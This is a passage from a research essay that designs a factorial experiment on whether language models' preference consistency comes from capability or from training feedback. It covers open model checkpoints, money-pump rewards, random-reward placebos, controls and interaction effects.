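|---|---|---|---|
| Base models of growing size | Larger models are more consistent | No change, except from what the pretraining text teaches | No change |
| Tuned models of equal capability | All are equally consistent | Models are more consistent if their examples followed one ranking | Models are more consistent if their own contradictions lowered their reward |
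| Kinds of choice absent from training | Gains appear wherever the model understands the options | Gains mostly disappear | Gains carry over only if the model learned to compare options |
| Choices where inconsistency costs nothing | Gains remain | Gains remain if the questions look familiar | Gains shrink or disappear |

Comparing base models can't settle much by itself. If larger ones choose more consistently, feedback can't be necessary for that, because nobody has scored their answers. But either capability or training pressure could explain the trend, since a larger model also learns more from the same text, including people's opinions and choices. Comparing tuned models of equal capability is a better test, because they should be equally consistent if capability is the cause.

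The researcher could train a model on choices between gambles, then test it on choices between apartments, which it was not trained on. If the gain in consistency disappears on apartments, that counts against capability as the cause, provided the model understands apartments as well as it understands gambles. A gain that carries over is harder to interpret, because feedback can also have broad effects. People who had lost money to a money pump became more consistent even in choices that nobody penalised.

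To create choices where inconsistency carries no penalty, the researcher could divide the training questions in half. In one half, the prompt would describe a trader who will act on the answers, and contradictions would lower the model's reward. In the other half, the prompt would describe a survey, and the answers would not affect the reward. If the model became consistent only when the prompt mentioned a trader, capability couldn't be the explanation, because the model has the same skill in both halves.

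### The design

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors being studied. Itzhak and colleagues used a small one, training each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets. The design here has five factors.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model size | 1 billion or 7 billion parameters |
| Pretraining length | 1 trillion or about 4 trillion tokens |
| Instruction data | None, answers that follow one ranking, or answers that contradict each other |
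| Preference tuning | No or yes |
| Reinforcement learning | None, mathematics, losses to a trader, random rewards for mathematics, or random losses for choices |

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations. Testing one factor at a time would take far fewer, but it couldn't show whether one cause works only when another is present.

Increasing a model's size and pretraining it for longer both raise its capability. If capability is what makes models consistent, a small model with long pretraining should choose about as consistently as an equally capable large model with short pretraining. If size matters for some other reason, the large model should still choose more consistently.

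The copies should come from before mid-training, the short late stage of base training in which Olmo 3 was trained on instructions and written-out reasoning. Early copies have a small disadvantage because they miss the smaller and smaller adjustments that developers usually make toward the end of training.

The two instruction datasets would contain the same questions, including several thousand choices between pairs of options. In one, all the answers would follow a single ranking, while in the other they would often form cycles. Within each dataset, a repeated pair should always get the same answer, so that neither dataset teaches the model to be unsure. Models trained on either would learn how to answer a choice question, but only the ranked dataset would push them toward consistency. A researcher who used only that dataset couldn't tell whether a gain in consistency came from the ranking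 or from learning to recognise that a question called for a choice.

Preference tuning should be a separate stage in the experiment because one Olmo 3 model became much more decisive during this kind of tuning. The answer pairs should come from other models, so that this stage doesn't also supply feedback. Ettinger and colleagues made many of Olmo 3 Instruct's pairs this way, taking the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

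### Models that already exist

The experiment needs open models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that companies selling access to closed models don't offer the base versions, so nobody can separate the effect of later training from other differences between models. Four open families cover much of what the experiment needs.

| Family | Sizes | Copies from base training | Later stages released |
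|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | None |
| Olmicro | Five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total | None in the main suite |
| Olmo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Thousands in total | Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | All saved copies | The same three, plus reinforcement learning directly on the 7B base model |

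Pythia is the best family for studying size by itself. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained all the models in a set on the same text in the same order, and saved a copy about every 2 billion tokens. But they stopped at 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining, which may be too few for rewards to have much effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 2 7B. A copy trained on 462 billion tokens reached only 8.5% on grade-school arithmetic, even when rewarded for correct answers. A different model, with one billion parameters, did improve after only 4 billion tokens, so the choice of training text matters as well as the amount.

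The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops Olmo, released the Olmicro models on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as a way to study modern language models with modest computing power. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and can be improved with rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to the news summary *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026). The smallest Olmicro may be too weak for tests of choice. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded all models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

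Olmo 2 fits the whole design best. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the three larger sizes, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists tuned copies of all four sizes. Researchers could start without training anything by testing the base model and three later stages at each size, 16 models in all.

These 16 models can't replace the full experiment, because Ai2 applied the stages in a fixed order. Every Olmo 2 model with reinforcement learning has also had instruction tuning and preference tuning. Including or omitting each of the three stages gives eight combinations, and Olmo 2 covers four. Olmo 3 7B adds a fifth, reinforcement learning alone. Neither family includes preference tuning alone, preference tuning with reinforcement learning, or instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

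Olmo 3's tuned models also differ in more than size. Ettinger and colleagues list separate datasets for the 7B and 32B reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, they allowed the 32B conversational model up to 16,000 tokens per answer, twice the limit for the 7B one.

Existing copies of Olmo 2 could fill only four of the design's 120 cells, the ones with no later training. A researcher would have to train models for the other 116, because none of the released models were trained on the planned datasets. Reusing the base models would still avoid the largest expense. Ai2 spent about 56 days producing Olmo 3 Think 32B, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, and base training took about 47 of those days.

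A difference between the 1B and 7B models could still be partly luck, because each Olmo base model comes from a single pretraining run. Additional seeds can show only how much the later training varies by chance. Pythia has repeated pretraining runs mainly at small sizes, with ten at 70 million parameters but one at 12 billion, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). Testing a few combinations at 13 and 32 billion parameters would at least show whether the trend continues.

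### Rewarding right answers and penalising contradictions

The mathematics version of reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and never compares one choice with another. If this version reduced cycles as much as the trader version did, models could become consistent without being penalized for contradicting themselves.

In the trader version, the model chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C in three separate conversations. Suppose it starts with A and picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a fee of 1, then B for C and another 1, then A for B and another 1. The model's answers commit it to all three trades, so it ends up with A again and has lost 3. The researcher could start every attempt with a reward of 10 and subtract the loss, so the model would get 7 for a cycle and 10 for any other set of answers.

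This reward never depends on which option is better. It penalises only the contradiction, much as Chu and Chu's money pump did with people.

As with mathematics, the model learns only when its attempts at the same questions differ. If it follows a ranking 60% of the time, the p(1 − p) formula gives cycles in 24% of attempts, and about 89% of groups of eight attempts will include both cycles and consistent answers. If it follows the ranking 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups will include both, so learning slows as the model improves.

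The trader could also exploit purchases, such as those of the buyer who spends 10 on (2, 4) when the prices are 1 and 2, and 10 on (4, 2) when the prices are 2 and 1. The trader can buy (4, 2) at the first prices and (2, 4) at the second, paying 8 each time, and sell both baskets to the buyer for 10 each. The profit is 4, or 20% of what the buyer spends. Andrews notes that measures of this kind are positive exactly when choices fail GARP, whereas the CCEI can occasionally miss a failure. He considers it a drawback that these measures can jump when a purchase changes slightly. That should matter less here, because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt.

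Andrews also suggests giving the model a single role within each batch of questions, such as a shopper or an investor. If the model imagined a different person in each conversation, its answers could contradict each other even if each person were consistent.

The model might avoid losses with a rule such as "take the option that comes first in the alphabet". To detect this, the test should include choices in which one option is clearly better, such as a choice between $10 and $5, described in words. These choices shouldn't affect the reward, or the model would also learn which options are good.

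### Why the experiment needs a placebo

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores even when the rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
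| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| An answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain that came from rewarding correct answers. A researcher who tested only rewards for correct answers would have credited the whole gain to learning from feedback.

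Training raised the score partly by reinforcing a habit that already worked. Before training, the model wrote computer code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by only about 8 points, so something else must also have improved.

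In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that this rule favours answers the model already tends to give. If so, random rewards could also reduce preference cycles by making the model's usual choices more frequent, and this reduction would look as if the model had learned from its losses.

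Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to leaked questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a 2025 competition held after the model's training data ended.

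An experiment that uses Olmo still needs the random-reward placebo. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Olmo 2 and Llama models little and made some worse, but Mao and colleagues found large gains in Olmo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked. The effect depended on when in base training they copied the model. After 3,896 billion tokens, random rewards added an average of 4.3 percentage points. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, they added 26.8. At other points in mid-training, the average effect was as low as a loss of 11.8 points.

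Ettinger and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave Olmo 3's base model random rewards, but Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some copies of Olmo 3 7B saved late in pretraining. Mao and colleagues used simpler problems (arithmetic rather than competition questions), which may explain the difference. A placebo result from one model and task can't be assumed to hold for another, so the experiment needs a random-reward placebo at every model size and pretraining length.

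The placebo must also use the same prompts as the training it is compared with. Mao and colleagues replaced mathematics questions with random tokens but left the instruction to solve a problem, and the score in one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also replaced the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. The design therefore includes random rewards for mathematics and random losses for choices. The random losses should occur as often as the real ones, so that the two versions differ only in whether a loss depends on a contradiction.

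Placebo results also vary widely between seeds. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. If half of all runs reach scores this high, the chance that an experiment includes none of them is one in eight with three seeds and one in 256 with eight.

Running eight seeds for each of the 96 combinations with reinforcement learning would take 768 runs. A first version could use only the copies with long pretraining, one instruction dataset and no preference tuning. With two sizes, four kinds of reward and eight seeds, it would take 64 runs.

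### Controls

Each of these controls rules out a different false explanation for a gain in consistency.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random option order | Mistaking a preference for the first position for a preference between options |
| Matched decisiveness | Mistaking firmer answers for a more consistent ranking |
| Equal thinking time | Crediting training with the effect of longer reasoning |
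| Equal capability | Crediting feedback or training pressure with a gain in general skill |
| Tests that a random chooser fails | Giving a good score to a model with no ranking |

Randomising the order of the options prevents a habit of favouring one position from looking like a ranking, but the habit still adds noise. Researchers should therefore ask every question in both orders and report the difference. Ge and colleagues calculate a score by averaging the gap between the choice rates in the two orders and subtracting that average from 1. A model that picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second has a gap of 0.6 and a score of 0.4.

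Decisiveness here means the average share of answers that go to the more popular option, so a model that splits its answers 60–40 on every question scores 0.6. For models that answer without written reasoning, the researcher can match decisiveness by reading the answer probabilities and shrinking the more decisive model's log-odds. Dividing them by about 11 turns a 99% preference into a 60% one without changing which option is ahead. This doesn't work as well for reasoning models, because making their output more random also changes their reasoning. For those, the researcher can ask each question many times and compare the most common answers.

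The experiment should limit written reasoning because reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. In an early experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, reinforcement learning lengthened the responses of a base model that had seen enough written reasoning, but not of one that had seen too little. A larger or longer-trained model might therefore gain more from a reward simply because it learned to write more. Every model should take the test once with no written reasoning and once with the same generous token limit. Unfinished answers should be counted separately, since discarding them could remove the hardest questions for only some models.

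Questions about the same options as the choice test, such as which of two gambles pays more on average, would match models on capability better than a general knowledge test, which isn't enough to establish that they are equal. The researcher could save copies of each model throughout training and compare those with the same score. Even then, the models wouldn't be equal in every way. Mao and colleagues found two copies of Olmo 2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, one copy's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%. Equal scores before training don't guarantee equal skill afterwards, so the models have to match when they take the choice test.

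The difficulty of passing by luck depends on the number of options. If a chooser tosses a coin for every pair among n options, the chance that its answers form one ranking is

n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

where n! is the number of possible rankings. The chance is about 12% with five options and about one in ten million with ten. The options themselves should be difficult enough to compare that the small models make mistakes, or there will be nothing for training to improve.

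### When two causes work together

Suppose the first version of the experiment produced the following rates of preference violations. The numbers are invented.

| | No reward | Losses to a trader |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 18% |
| Large model | 16% | 4% |

Scale alone reduces violations by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 16%. Reward alone reduces them by 2, from 20% to 18%. If the two effects simply added up, the large rewarded model would have 6 points fewer violations than the small unrewarded one. It has 16 fewer, so 10 points belong to neither cause alone. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the calculation is

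(16 − 4) − (20 − 18) = 10

A researcher who studied only large models would find that the reward removed 12 points and might conclude that feedback was the main cause. Another who compared only rewarded models would find a 14-point fall with size and might credit capability. Both measurements would be correct, but the two researchers would be crediting the same 10 points to different causes.

Such a result could arise because losses help only a model skilled enough to find out what it did wrong. Camerer and Hogarth saw this pattern in people, whose performance improved with pay mainly when they already had a good method. In Mao and colleagues' experiment on models, pretraining and reward together raised scores far more than either did alone. Rewards for correct arithmetic added 0.4 points to the score of a copy of Olmo 2 7B pretrained on 34 billion tokens, and 79.5 points to that of a copy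 pretrained on 3,896 billion.

Whether two causes appear to interact can depend on whether the researcher measures their effects in percentage points or in proportions. If scale and reward each halved violations, the rate would be 20% with neither, 10% with either one alone and 5% with both. The combined reduction would be 15 points instead of the 20 that adding the separate reductions predicts, even though each cause had the same proportional effect with or without the other. The invented result still shows an interaction when measured in proportions. Scale alone leaves 80% of the violations and reward alone leaves 90%, so without an interaction the two together would leave 72%, or a rate of 14.4%. The rate with both in the invented result is 4%.

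Decisiveness could still explain the entire result. If the violations are cycles among three options, we would expect these four rates from models that share the same ranking and follow it about 72%, 80%, 76% and 96% of the time. The researcher would have to match the models on decisiveness before concluding that scale and reward had improved the ranking itself.

Chance could also produce an apparent interaction, because the calculation combines the errors in four averages. If the violation rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points in every cell, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 4/√n, where n is the number of seeds per cell. That is 4.6 points with three seeds and 2.8 with eight. An interaction of 10 points would be about twice the standard error with three seeds and three and a half times with eight.

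If the placebo's random losses reduced the large model's violations from 16% to 9%, they would account for 7 of the 12 percentage points that had seemed to come from the trader. Only the other 5 would be evidence that the model learned from its contradictions.
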